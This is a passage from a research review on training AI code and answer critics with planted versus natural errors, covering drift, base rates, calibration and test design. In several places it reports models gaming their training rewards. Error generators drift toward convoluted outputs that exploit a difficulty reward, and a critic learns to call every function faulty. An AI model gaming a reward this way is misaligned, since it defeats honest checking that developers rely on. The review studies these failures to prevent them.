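Research on theorem proving shows more clearly what drift looks like. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained one model to invent practice theorems and another to prove them. They planted no errors, but they again rewarded the first model for difficult theorems. Over a long training run, the share of its theorems with conclusions of the form "A or B" rose above 80%, compared with less than 10% in the target problems, and the conclusions became nearly ten times as long. The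 prover could solve more of these theorems than before, but made less progress on the target problems.

To limit this drift, Bailey and colleagues had a frozen copy of the original model score each theorem for clarity and for relevance to an unsolved target problem. They multiplied this score by the difficulty reward, so a convoluted theorem received little reward even if its difficulty was suitable. The projected share of target problems solved in the long run rose only from 65.5% to 67.1%. Freezing the inventor prevents drift completely, but it gave worse results than letting the inventor drift, because the prover soon mastered everything the frozen inventor produced.

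A judge can also learn what real examples look like. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* proposes this as future work, and *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) tries it outside bug generation by training a judge and a generator against each other. Training was unstable on one task, and some tasks needed a judge much larger than the generator. If applied to planted errors, such a judge would learn to tell them from natural ones, so it would also penalise differences that don't harm the critic.

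*Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) rewards generated repair tasks for being useful in training, whether or not they resemble real ones. It estimates how training on a generated task would change the model's parameters and compares that with the change from a set of trusted tasks. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two changes, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. An odd-looking bug can therefore earn full reward if it would change the model in the same direction as the trusted tasks. The model improved from 42.6% to 50.4% on SWE-bench Verified in three rounds, but the ablations removed other parts of the system, so it is unclear how much this reward contributed.

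Xiao and colleagues also ran five rival methods. Four peaked and then declined, but the bug-planting method from *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* improved for four rounds and had nearly levelled off by the fifth. In that method, the generator removes code or reverses past changes, which restricts the generator without limiting it to a short list of small edits. The same paper also advises developers to keep the generator close to its original instructions and to stop before it has fully learned to exploit the reward.

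It takes fewer resources to put real examples in the generator's prompt. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave a question generator up to five human-written questions at a time and also trained the solver on such questions. Using 1% of a collection of 232,000 questions raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 53.7 to 55.1, and using 5% raised it to 56.7. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) instead draws 20% of the solver's training problems from those generated earlier. This preserves variety but can't add realism that the earlier problems lacked.

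### What an anchored critic would look like

Nobody in these studies trained a critic with both of Choi and colleagues' anchors. Juneja and colleagues come closest with their step-scoring model, but their generator earned its reward for fooling that model, not for resembling real errors. An anchored version for critics could work like this:

1. The generator plants an error in a checked answer and records what is wrong. A test or a panel of other models confirms that the change did harm.
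2. The critic writes several critiques, and a grader who has the record marks which ones identify the error.
3. The generator earns reward if some critiques succeed and others fail, plus a small amount for similarity to a reference set of natural errors from the model under review.
4. Some of the critic's training examples are reference errors, and others are correct answers.

The correct answers in the fourth step are the largest change from the original. The fixer was trained only on faulty work, and a critic trained that way would learn to report an error every time.

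The natural errors used as references would also need to be corrected with as few changes as possible, so that each edit contains little besides the mistake and can be compared with a planted one. For essays or analyses, the embedding of an edit would probably reflect its topic more than its error, so comparing descriptions of the errors might work better.

Using a grader adds another way for the generated errors to drift away from real ones. A unit test gives the same result every time, but a grader can be wrong about a subtle or disputable claim. The generator would then earn reward for errors that the grader misjudges, as well as for errors that are hard for the critic to catch.

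How far the repair results carry over is uncertain, because BugSourceBench covers single Python functions and the fixer saw which tests had failed. Three larger models that Choi and colleagues tested repaired 45% to 50% of the natural errors with that information and 13% to 20% without it. A critic usually has to find the error without such help.

### Signs of drift during training

The clearest sign that planted errors have drifted from real ones would be a critic that keeps improving on new planted errors while its recall on a fixed set of natural errors falls. Waiting for that sign wastes training, so a developer should also monitor the planted errors directly.

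Validity checks are of little use for keeping generated errors close to real ones. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), a task generator collapsed into one family of problems. When the researchers penalised that family, the generator moved to easy string-manipulation tasks, which made up 99.9% of its valid output. Its tasks still passed the automatic validity checks 99.7% of the time. A difficulty score would have revealed this collapse, because the solver succeeded every time on 88.6% of the tasks, but it would not reveal a generator that repeats one kind of medium-difficulty error.

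Simple measures of variety can mislead as well. Yu and colleagues found that the variety of word pairs in an unanchored generator's questions fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It then recovered, but only because the questions had become much longer, which was also the main reason they got harder. A developer should track the length of planted edits and compare variety only between edits of similar length.

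Error types should be counted only among the errors that the critic sometimes catches and sometimes misses, because those are the ones it learns from. A count across everything the generator produces would hide how narrow that set can be. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sampled evenly across four programming languages, but only 13 of 63 groups of repair attempts on generated bugs had mixed results, and those 13 came from a few of the original problems.

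Once the generator is rewarded for similarity to the references, that similarity is a poor way to tell whether its errors are still realistic. Measuring similarity with a second embedding model, not used in the reward, would be a better check. Choi and colleagues got almost the same average fix rate, 36.4%, when they used a different embedding model for the reward, so a developer could train with one and monitor with the other. Someone should also regularly read a sample of the errors. Bailey and colleagues wrote their judge's instructions by looking through generated theorems during a long trial run and noting what was wrong with them.

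## Adding a few natural errors and a realistic share of correct work

A developer with a few hundred natural errors can train the critic on them directly as well as use them to steer a generator. How much this training helps depends on when the critic sees the errors and how much correct work comes with them. The most informative experiment on both points used small bug detectors rather than critics. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) separated two problems that people often conflate. Planted bugs differ in kind from real ones, and training sets contain a far higher proportion of bugs than real code does.

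### One detector, three tests

One type of bug they studied is variable misuse, where a programmer writes the name of the wrong variable. The slides by He and colleagues give an example, which here has slightly tidier code. The program adds up all the numbers in a table *A*:

```
total = 0
for i in range(len(A)):
    for j in range(len(A[i])):
        total += A[i][j]
```

The last line could go wrong in two ways:

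```
        total += A[i][i]          (real bug)
        total += A[i][total]      (planted bug)
```

The real bug comes from confusing two variables that do similar jobs. The planted bug uses a randomly chosen variable, a running total, as a column number, which hardly anyone would do.

The team took CuBERT, a model pre-trained on source code, and trained it on equal numbers of correct functions and functions with a planted variable misuse. They then tested it in three ways.

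| Test set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 336 planted bugs, 336 correct functions | 94% | 91% |
| 336 real bugs, the same 336 correct functions | 87% | 35% |
| The same 336 real bugs, 61,539 correct functions | 3% | 35% |

Switching to real bugs cut recall by more than half. Precision also fell a little because the detector caught fewer bugs but raised the same false alarms, since the first two tests used the same correct functions.

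The second test had equal numbers of faulty and correct functions, so its false-alarm rate follows from the other two figures:

recall × (1 − precision) / precision = 0.35 × 0.13 / 0.87 ≈ 5.2%

Now suppose the detector reads 100,000 functions, of which 0.5% contain a bug. It catches 175 of the 500 bugs and raises about 5,200 false alarms on the other 99,500 functions, so its precision is about 3%, as in the third test. The detector's recall is therefore lower because of the kind of bug, while the rarity of bugs lowered its precision.

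Even 0.5% may be too high. He et al. cite an estimate of about one faulty program for every 2,000 correct ones. At that rate, the same detector's precision would be about 0.3%.

### Planted bugs first, then real ones

For training, the team planted 147,409 variable misuses and paired them with as many correct functions. They also searched the histories of open-source projects and found 626 real variable misuses, which they combined with 118,888 correct functions from the same projects. For wrong operators, such as "<" where the programmer meant ">", they planted about 151,000 bugs and combined 872 real ones with 73,015 correct functions. The test bugs came from other projects.

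| Training | Variable misuse: precision / recall | Wrong operator: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs only | 3.4% / 35.4% | 9.7% / 49.1% |
| Real bugs only, at a realistic rate | 0% / 0% | 47.7% / 25.9% |
| Both sets mixed together | 5.7% / 24.1% | 13.0% / 41.6% |
| Planted bugs, then planted bugs at a realistic rate | 35.6% / 6.3% | 26.9% / 5.9% |
| Planted bugs, then real bugs at a realistic rate | 64.8% / 13.7% | 52.3% / 44.0% |

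The last two rows are the cleanest comparison, because they differ only in the bugs used in the second phase. Real bugs doubled recall on variable misuse and raised it sevenfold on wrong operators, and precision rose too. This is good evidence that natural errors can teach a detector something that randomly planted ones don't. It is weaker evidence about planted errors that someone chose with care.

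Converted into counts, the variable-misuse results show that the detector trained only on planted bugs caught 119 of the 336 real bugs and raised about 3,350 false alarms. After a second training phase with planted bugs at a realistic rate, it caught 21 and raised about 38 false alarms. With real bugs in that phase, it caught 46 and raised about 25. A programmer could use the last detector, although it missed 290 bugs.

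Two-phase training worked less well on a third type of bug, swapped function arguments. It reached 73.7% precision but caught only 14 of 246 bugs, and it ranked functions no better overall than training on planted bugs alone.

### Why the order mattered

In the mixed training set, planted variable misuses outnumbered real ones by 235 to 1. He et al. conclude that the detector received too little signal from the real bugs. The mix also had the wrong base rate, since about 36% of its functions were faulty. Repeating the real bugs or giving them more weight might have fixed the first problem, but they didn't report trying either.

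Training on real bugs alone failed on variable misuse for a different reason. About 99.5% of the functions in that training set were correct, so the detector learned to report nothing, which made it right about 99.5% of the time. A detector trained first on planted bugs can already spot some suspicious variables. Training on real bugs then only has to change which of them it reports, which probably takes fewer examples than learning the task from scratch.

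Pre-training on code also helped. A graph neural network without it went through the same two phases and caught only 4 of the 336 variable misuses. So a few hundred real bugs are enough for a model already pre-trained on code, where "enough" means only that they made a large difference.

Training on too few real examples can lower a detector's recall. As the team used more of the real training set, recall fell at first and began to rise only at around 16 to 32% of the set, or very roughly 100 to 200 variable misuses. Each increase added correct functions along with the bugs, so with a small amount of real data, the detector may have learned to flag fewer functions before it learned much about real bugs.

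### What the correct examples do

Part of the base-rate problem needs no new training. Suppose a well-calibrated detector, trained on equal numbers of faulty and correct functions, gives a function a 90% chance of being faulty. Those are odds of 9 to 1. If only 0.5% of functions are faulty in practice, the odds become

9 × (0.005 / 0.995) ≈ 0.045

which is a probability of about 4%. To be right half the time, the detector should report a function only when it is at least 99.5% confident. A developer can make this correction by raising the threshold, provided that faulty and correct functions otherwise look as they did in training.

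Training on more correct code, however, also improved the order in which the detector ranked functions, which raising the threshold can't do. He and colleagues measured this with average precision, which summarises precision over all possible thresholds. They kept the same real bugs in the second phase and increased the number of correct functions from one per bug to the original ratio, about 190 per bug for variable misuse and 84 for wrong operators. On a scale of 0 to 100, average precision rose from 7.4 to 21.0 for variable misuse and from 19.8 to 39.9 for wrong operators.

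The improvement may have come from more varied correct code rather than from the realistic ratio. The number of correct functions rose from hundreds to around 100,000, so the detector was also trained on a much wider range of code that looks odd but works. For a critic, I expect that variety to matter at least as much as the exact proportion.

### Starting with harder planted bugs

He and colleagues planted their bugs at random. A year earlier, Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt (2021), in *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair*, had tried adversarial selection instead. Their system, BugLab, trains a bug selector against a bug detector, using no real bugs at all:

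1. Fixed rules list the changes that could put a bug into a function, such as swapping a variable, an operator or a small constant. One short example function allows 63 of them.
2. The selector picks five of these changes, and the detector trains on the five altered versions and the original.
3. Software finds which of the five gave the detector the highest loss, and the selector trains to make that choice more likely.

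The selector's bugs became harder to find, but Allamanis and colleagues say they weren't necessarily realistic. Swapped arguments made up 24% of the selector's bugs but 12% of a collection of 2,374 real bugs, and wrong constants made up 12% of the selector's bugs but 4% of the real ones. Some of the selector's changes weren't bugs, such as replacing "== −1" with "<= −1" to check the result of a text search that never returns less than −1.

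A detector trained with the selector located and repaired 24.2% of the real bugs, compared with 21.2% for one trained on random choices. But it accepted only 32.9% of the same functions as free of bugs after developers had fixed them, while the detector trained on random choices accepted 47.5%. The researchers also ran their best detector on popular Python packages, and only 19 of 1,000 warnings were real bugs.

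He and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they compared BugLab's bugs with random ones, using the same type of network for both. Training on BugLab's bugs raised recall on real variable misuses from 36% to 51% and on wrong operators from 43% to 56%. Precision fell from 1.3% to 1.2% on variable misuses and from 5.6% to 3.1% on wrong operators.

The detector flagged more of the faulty functions, but the gain in recall almost disappeared when it also had to point to the right place. Recall on variable misuse was then about 16% with random bugs and 15% with BugLab's, and recall on wrong operators was 36% and 37%.

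BugLab's bugs did better as preparation for real ones. After a second phase of training on real bugs, the detector first trained on BugLab's bugs caught 32% of wrong operators at 52% precision, compared with 12% at 45% precision for the detector first trained on random bugs. Neither caught more than 4 of the 336 variable misuses, and BugLab's training differed in other ways, so this is only a hint that hard planted errors followed by natural ones work well together.

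### What has changed with large pretrained critics

CuBERT needed a large set of planted bugs before it could report variable misuse, but current models can review code without that preparation. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested reviewers on bugs in proposed code changes, and the five most important findings from Claude Opus 5 covered 71.9% of them. This figure measures recall and leaves out false alarms, but it suggests that a developer starting from a strong model no longer needs planted errors to teach the basic task and can concentrate on errors the model misses.

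Correct examples are still just as important. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models to judge short Python functions, half of which had a planted bug. The models earned a fixed reward for answering "correct", whether or not the function was correct, and a larger one for giving an input that exposed a bug. In one run, a 3-billion-parameter model trained only on faulty functions. After 10 steps it called 92% of faulty functions faulty, compared with 26% when training included correct ones. By step 30 it also called every correct function faulty, although it had accepted 80% of them before training.

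Including correct work doesn't help if the reward for reporting bugs is too high. When the average reward for trying to expose a bug in a faulty function was initially twice that for answering "correct", two models still accepted 79% and 78% of correct functions after 100 steps. When it was three times as high, they accepted only 45% and 52%.

Models that repair code show the same problem. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained models on programs that always contained a planted bug, rewarding the models for passing tests. After this training, a 4-billion-parameter model left 19.3% of correct programs unchanged, down from 30.6%. Adding 1,055 correct programs to the 5,274 faulty ones, with a reward for leaving the correct ones unchanged, raised that share to 73.7%, but successful repairs fell from 55.1% to 50.6%. In a 9-billion-parameter model, successful repairs fell less,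 from 63.9% to 61.3%.

Some of this depends on the prompt. When instructed to check for a bug and return the program unchanged if there was none, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model left 68.3% of correct programs unchanged. Developers should therefore allow for "no error" in the prompt before concluding that a critic needs more examples of correct work.

### How much correct work to include

A realistic share of correct answers can be a bad choice for reinforcement learning. If 95% of the training answers are correct and the critic is rewarded for each right verdict, it can earn 95% of the maximum reward by approving everything. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, had the opposite problem. They trained critics on a model's own solutions to mathematics problems, and most of the solutions were wrong. The critics tended to learn to call every solution wrong, so the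 team switched to equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

Critics trained by imitation are less sensitive to the share of correct work in their training data, but it still affects how far their confidence can be trusted. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to judge whether coding agents had solved a task. They kept the size of the training set fixed and varied the ratio of successful to failed attempts.

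| Successful to failed attempts | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 | 0.080 |
| 1:1 | 0.782 | 0.132 |
| 1:2 | 0.789 | 0.235 |
| 1:4 | 0.789 | 0.185 |
| 1:8 | 0.778 | 0.349 |

(These results are for attempts by one agent, Qwen3-Coder-Flash. Calibration error is the average gap between the judge's confidence and how often it is right.)

The ratio of successful to failed attempts barely changed how well the judge ranked them, but the judge's confidence became much less reliable when failures dominated. In the 2022 result, by contrast, more correct code improved the ranking. One likely reason is that Shum and colleagues had to remove failed attempts to make room for successful ones, while He and colleagues added correct functions and kept every bug.

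### Recent evidence on mixing natural and planted errors

None of these newer studies repeats the 2022 comparison with a critic that writes comments. Shum and colleagues come closest, having trained judges on attempts at tasks from real bug reports, tasks with planted bugs, and both. The AUROC was 0.776 with SWE-Gym's real tasks alone, 0.781 with *SWE-smith*'s mostly planted bugs, and 0.813 with both. But judges trained only on SWE-rebench, another collection of real tasks, reached 0.814, and adding the planted tasks lowered this to 0.807. In all these sets the agents produced the failures themselves, so the experiment mixed sources of tasks more than kinds of error.

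*OS-Oracle* (2025) trained critics for agents that operate a computer. It paired the same 50,000 correct actions with either 50,000 synthetic mistakes or 50,000 negative examples annotated by a GPT model. The synthetic mistakes gave clearly better results, but the two sets may also have differed in label accuracy, so this doesn't show that synthetic mistakes are better in themselves.

The evidence for finishing training with natural errors therefore still comes mainly from small detectors. Doing so is a reasonable default for critics because it takes little effort to try. Chi and Wang's step scorer, for instance, was trained only on planted errors and remained weak on natural mathematical errors, so a short second phase of training on natural errors would be an obvious experiment. Choi and colleagues instead mixed in reference bugs throughout training, which suits a generator that keeps producing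 new errors.

### A practical order of steps

1. **Set natural errors aside first.** Collect and check a few hundred, then divide them by project or problem into training, validation and test sets before generating anything. He and colleagues used half for training and a quarter for each of the others.

2. **Measure the untrained critic.** Use a prompt that allows "no error", and record which natural errors it misses and how often it objects to correct work. If it already catches a type of error reliably, planting thousands more will probably add little.

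3. **Train on planted errors and correct work in similar numbers.** Give the correct work the same harmless edits as the faulty work. Choose errors that the critic sometimes misses, and check that they are really errors.

4. **Finish with natural errors.** Keep them separate from the much larger planted set, or give them enough weight to matter. Include plenty of varied correct work from the same sources, especially work that looks suspicious but isn't wrong. In reinforcement learning, keep the two verdicts balanced enough that the critic can't do well by always giving the same one.

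5. **Set the threshold for the real base rate.** The highest false-alarm rate that still gives the desired precision is

   recall × base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision

With 60% recall and a 5% base rate of errors, a critic can reach 75% precision only if it flags no more than about 1% of correct examples. Measuring such a low rate takes thousands of correct examples, because 200 would produce only about two false alarms. *BitsAI-CR* (2025), which describes a code reviewer in daily use, prioritizes precision over recall and also tracks how many flagged lines were later changed.

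6. **Replace the natural errors when the model under review changes.** Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. The base rate changes too, as the model makes fewer mistakes. As *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes, a change in measured precision may therefore come from the model rather than the verifier. Tracking recall and the false-alarm rate separately avoids this confusion.

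## Testing whether the planted errors worked

Unrealistic errors may be good training material, but they make a poor final test. Training data only has to improve the critic, whereas a test has to predict how the critic will do on the errors it meets in use. A high score on new planted errors shows that the critic can catch errors from the same generator, but not that the skill carries over to natural errors, which is the point in dispute. A developer who trains on unrealistic errors therefore needs natural test errors at least as much as one who trains on realistic errors.

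Natural test sets have faults too. Some of their labels are wrong, and they contain only errors that somebody noticed.

### Real and planted bugs in the same designs

*RTLReviewBench*, which Yasir Mahmud released in November 2026, measures the gap most cleanly. It covers Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The main set has 114 designs, each with a specification, a correct version and a faulty one. Of the faulty versions, 97 are failed attempts by Qwen2.5-Coder models, and engineers planted the bugs in the other 17. Twelve general-purpose models saw one version at a time and judged, without running it, whether it met the specification.

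For 42 of the designs with a model's natural bug, Mahmud also had a version with a planted bug, such as a swapped operator or a flipped comparison. Each model reviewed both versions, which gives 504 pairs. The models missed the natural bug in 28 pairs (5.6%) and the planted bug in 9 (1.8%). They rejected the same correct versions 22% of the time in one set of reviews and 21% in the other, so they hadn't simply become stricter.

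Pairing matters because some designs are harder to review than others. McNemar's test, which *Operating with Data* explains, uses only the pairs with different outcomes. If a model catches both bugs in a design, or misses both, the pair doesn't show which bug was harder to catch. Suppose the models missed both bugs in three of the 504 pairs. Then they missed only the natural bug in 25 pairs and only the planted one in 6. If the two kinds were equally hard to catch, a split at least that uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 tries.

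The evidence is a little weaker than this suggests, because the test treats the 504 pairs as independent. They come from only 42 designs, and several models can miss the same deceptive bug. Llama 3.3 70B alone accounts for 9 of the 28 natural misses and 4 of the 9 planted ones. But ten of the twelve models missed more natural bugs than planted ones, so the difference isn't due to Llama alone.

The planted bugs were also of the simplest kind, so the result shows that one-operator changes make too easy a test, but not that all planted bugs would. Apart from Llama, no model missed more than one of the 42 planted bugs, so a developer could hardly have used them to choose between the other eleven models.

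Planted bugs also don't measure false alarms, which were the larger problem. On the full set of 114 designs, the models rejected correct versions 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. Eleven models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but they rejected anywhere from 2% to 59% of the correct designs.

A similar gap appears in reviews of scientific papers. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted contradictions in machine-learning papers, and their AI reviewer caught more than 70% of those that affected a main claim. On papers withdrawn by their authors because of real mistakes, the reviewer raised a concern similar to the stated reason in only 26% of cases. This comparison is much less clean than the one in hardware because most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, so the difference in subject may explain part of the drop.

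### A blind spot made of wrong labels

When Mahmud's set had its original 120 designs, most models seemed to miss 30 to 50% of the bugs from one source, a fine-tuned code generator. These bugs looked like a type of natural error that reviewers couldn't detect.

Three of that generator's ten "bugs" were not real errors. Their logic was identical to the correct version's, but the code delayed an output update by more than half of the test's clock cycle, so the simulator checked the correct output at the wrong time and reported a failure. Three designs from another source had similar problems with their values at the start of the simulation. For one of these, all twelve models had correctly judged the "faulty" version to be sound.

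These six designs, 5% of the total, accounted for 59 of the 118 apparent misses. Once Mahmud removed them, nine of the twelve models missed none of the fine-tuned generator's bugs. This problem grows as the reviewers improve, as it does in training sets built from a critic's misses.

*What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?* (Zhu and Ranawat, 2026), the source of most of Mahmud's bugs, found that such details can reverse a conclusion. In one group of repair attempts, giving the model a specification seemed to help under one checking method and hurt under another. Nearly all the disagreement came from how the two methods treated resets and the first clock cycle.

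A developer should therefore look by hand at any error that almost every critic misses before deciding that critics have a blind spot.

### Errors that nobody found

Even with perfect labels, a natural test set such as OpenAI's Human Detected Bugs leaves out the errors that nobody found. If those errors are harder to catch, a critic's recall on the set will be higher than its recall on all natural errors.

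CRBugBench, the benchmark in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, gives some idea of how much too high. It has 1,000 review tasks from 98 public software projects, half for bugs that human reviewers pointed out before a change was merged and half for bugs found afterwards. To find the later bugs, the researchers started from fixes, used the project's history to identify the change that had last touched the repaired lines, and had a model check that this change introduced the bug.

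In its top five comments, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that people found before merging and 64.2% of those they found later. All ten models tested did worse on the later bugs, by 15 to 23 percentage points.

For a critic that works beside a human reviewer, the lower figure is the more useful one, because the reviewer has already caught the first group. The two groups may differ in other ways, though. The code changes aren't the same, and tracing a bug back through a project's history can blame the wrong change. (In a sample of 40 tasks from both groups, the researchers judged 37 to be valid.)

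The kind of bug also matters. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high if it was visible in the changed lines, and 1.9 times as high if it was severe. On 800 tasks from private company code, where fewer bugs were visible in the changed lines, performance fell by up to 25.5%. A critic's score on well-known public projects may therefore be a poor predictor of its performance on a company's own code.

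Bugs found after merging are still bugs that somebody found. Developers have several ways to get closer to the rest.

Bug reports, corrections and withdrawn papers later reveal errors that got past the first reviewers. Waiting for them can take so long that the model that made the errors is no longer in use.

**Asking independent experts.** *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which had 45 scientists assess reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, found little overlap between the issues different human reviewers raised, so one reviewer's list is a very incomplete test. The overlap between two lists also helps to estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. If one expert finds 40 errors, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists, the second expert found 30% of the first one's errors. If the second expert also found 30% of all errors, there are about 100,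 and 42 remain unnoticed. The true number is probably higher, because both experts are likely to find the obvious errors.

One way to check for an error is to run the work. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) used programs that passed the tests the model could see but failed hidden ones, as ChatGPT's sorting function would have. An AI auditor caught 10.7% of these faulty programs in one reading and 30.0% in eight, but it also flagged 16.0% of correct programs at least once in eight readings. Hidden tests can be unfair, though. Two model raters judged that the specification didn't settle the right output for 44 of the 57 faulty programs that three families of auditor never flagged.

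One way to test a critic is to have people check the mistakes it reports. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran an AI checker on published machine-learning papers, and people confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it reported in a sample of 60 papers. Peer reviewers had presumably missed most of these mistakes. This test measures precision on unnoticed errors but not recall, so the researchers also planted 90 mistakes in other papers, and the checker caught 60% of them.

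Planted errors are thus still useful for testing, as long as nobody assumes that a critic's recall on them matches its recall in real use. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) warns that a language model may plant errors that other language models easily notice, which would make AI reviewers look better than they are.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, suggests using planted errors to correct a count of natural ones. If a critic finds 30 natural errors of some type and catches 10% of planted errors of that type, there may be about 300 natural errors in total. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the natural ones, and it cannot be made when the critic catches none of the planted errors. Litvak planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and there were seven that no system caught. All seven were omissions, such as the deletion of a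 statement that the researchers had reported all their measures.

### An experiment that could decide the question

Experiments such as *BugPilot* changed the realism and difficulty of errors together. A developer could separate the effects of the two by training critics on four sets of planted errors. The examples below use the function that returns the elements two lists share, in sorted order.

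| | Probably easy to catch | Probably hard to catch |
|---|---|---|
| **Realistic** | Leave out the line that sorts the list | Turn the sorted list back into a set |
| **Unrealistic** | Reverse the list if its length is a multiple of seven | Sort by a rule that misplaces only numbers above two billion |

The labels in the top row are guesses, so the developer would measure difficulty by having the starting critic review each error eight times. Errors it catches six or seven times could count as easy, and those it catches one to three times as hard. To test realism, people who don't know where an error came from could judge whether someone might have made it by accident. The developer could also check realism by training a classifier to distinguish planted errors from natural ones, provided that the two sets have the same lengths and formatting.

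A fifth critic would train on natural errors, half of them easy and half hard by the same measure. Without it, the experiment could show which planted errors work best but not whether natural errors work even better. The untrained critic should be tested too, with a good prompt, because a weak one can make any training look successful. In *RTLReviewBench*, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict instead of a short reason after it.

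The five training sets should be alike in everything else:

- **Number and type.** Each set has the same number of errors, with the same mix of types. Otherwise the experiment would confuse realism with coverage.
- **Labels.** Every corrected version passes a test that the faulty version fails, and someone checks a sample from each set. The comparison in *OS-Oracle* lacked this control.
- **Explanations.** One model writes them all, with the faulty and corrected versions in front of it.
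- **Correct work.** Each set has the same share of correct programs, with harmless edits wherever the faulty ones have traces of editing.

The test errors should all be natural and come from several sources, such as the critic's own base model, a model from another family, and people. BugSourceBench showed how much a repairer's gains can differ between sources. Some of the errors should be ones people found late. A separate set of new planted errors from each generator would help with diagnosis but wouldn't count towards the result.

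### How many errors and training runs it takes

Suppose one critic catches 60% of natural errors and another 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each critic needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470

test errors if the two critics review different ones. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses this kind of formula.

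Giving both critics the same errors reduces the number, because they will often agree. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the general reason, which is that the uncertainty in the difference shrinks when two models' scores rise and fall together. By the corresponding formula for McNemar's test, the total depends on how often exactly one of the critics catches an error:

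| Errors that only one critic catches | Shared test errors needed |
|---|---|
| 47%, as with unrelated verdicts | 1,470 |
| 30% | 940 |
| 20% | 630 |
| 10% | 310 |

CRBugBench's 1,000 public tasks would be enough in the last three cases, but its 500 later-found bugs would be enough only in the last. Several errors from one project provide less information than the same number from different projects. However, running each critic several times on every error reduces the noise, and the sample-size formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) accounts for these repeated runs.

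A large test set doesn't remove the variation between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the random seed across three training runs affected the results more than any change to the data or method did, with a standard deviation of about 4.4 percentage points. If critics vary as much, detecting a five-point difference between two training sets takes about 12 training runs on each, even with unlimited errors in the test set.

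If the experiment crosses realism with difficulty, the comparison of realistic with unrealistic errors can pool the easy and hard sets on each side, so six runs per set are enough. Testing whether realism matters more for easy errors than for hard ones takes about four times as many runs. That is probably feasible only with small critics, and the result might not hold for large ones.

### What to report and how to read it

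Recall is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. Dong compared two auditors on the same programs. When only findings serious enough to block the work were counted, the first auditor caught 30.0% of faulty programs and the second caught 3.6%. When all findings were counted, the first caught 34.5% and the second caught 59.1%. The second auditor graded most of its findings as minor. A fair comparison would therefore use recall at a common false-alarm rate, along with the precision this would give at the real base rate.

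Complaints about supposedly correct work also need checking, since some will be right. Dong found real defects in items meant to be clean. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) offer a useful example in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted subtle, clear and blatant errors in 30 recent papers and reported how many each AI reviewer caught at each level. They also had each reviewer assess a clean copy of every paper, then used other models, calculations and the cited papers to decide which complaints were false. Most of the systems had false complaint rates below 10%, but breaking the results down by subject and field showed that complaints about mathematics were wrong 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

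The explanations also need checking. In *RTLReviewBench*, Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty designs but identified the defect in only 41%.

If critics trained on hard, unrealistic errors did as well on natural errors as critics trained on hard, realistic ones, realism would be optional for that kind of work. A statistically insignificant difference wouldn't be enough to establish this, because a small experiment can miss a real difference. The developer should decide beforehand how large a loss is tolerable, say three points of recall, and accept the unrealistic errors only if the confidence interval rules out a larger loss. Severe errors should have a separate, stricter limit.

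When a critic does badly, the pattern of its failures often suggests where to look first.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Catches new planted errors but misses natural ones from every source | Telltale signs or poor coverage | Make harmless edits to correct work, then compare recall by error type |
| Misses mainly its own base model's errors | Shared mistaken beliefs | Try a critic from another model family |
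| Catches more errors but also rejects more correct work | Too little correct work in training, or too high a reward for reporting | Add varied correct work or lower the reward |
| Does well on errors found early and badly on those found late | Training errors too obvious, or too little context | Add harder errors and let the critic see the whole project |
| Gives the right verdict for the wrong reason | Reward for verdicts alone | Grade the explanation |
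| Misses the same few errors as nearly every other critic | Wrong labels or an unclear task | Check those errors by hand |
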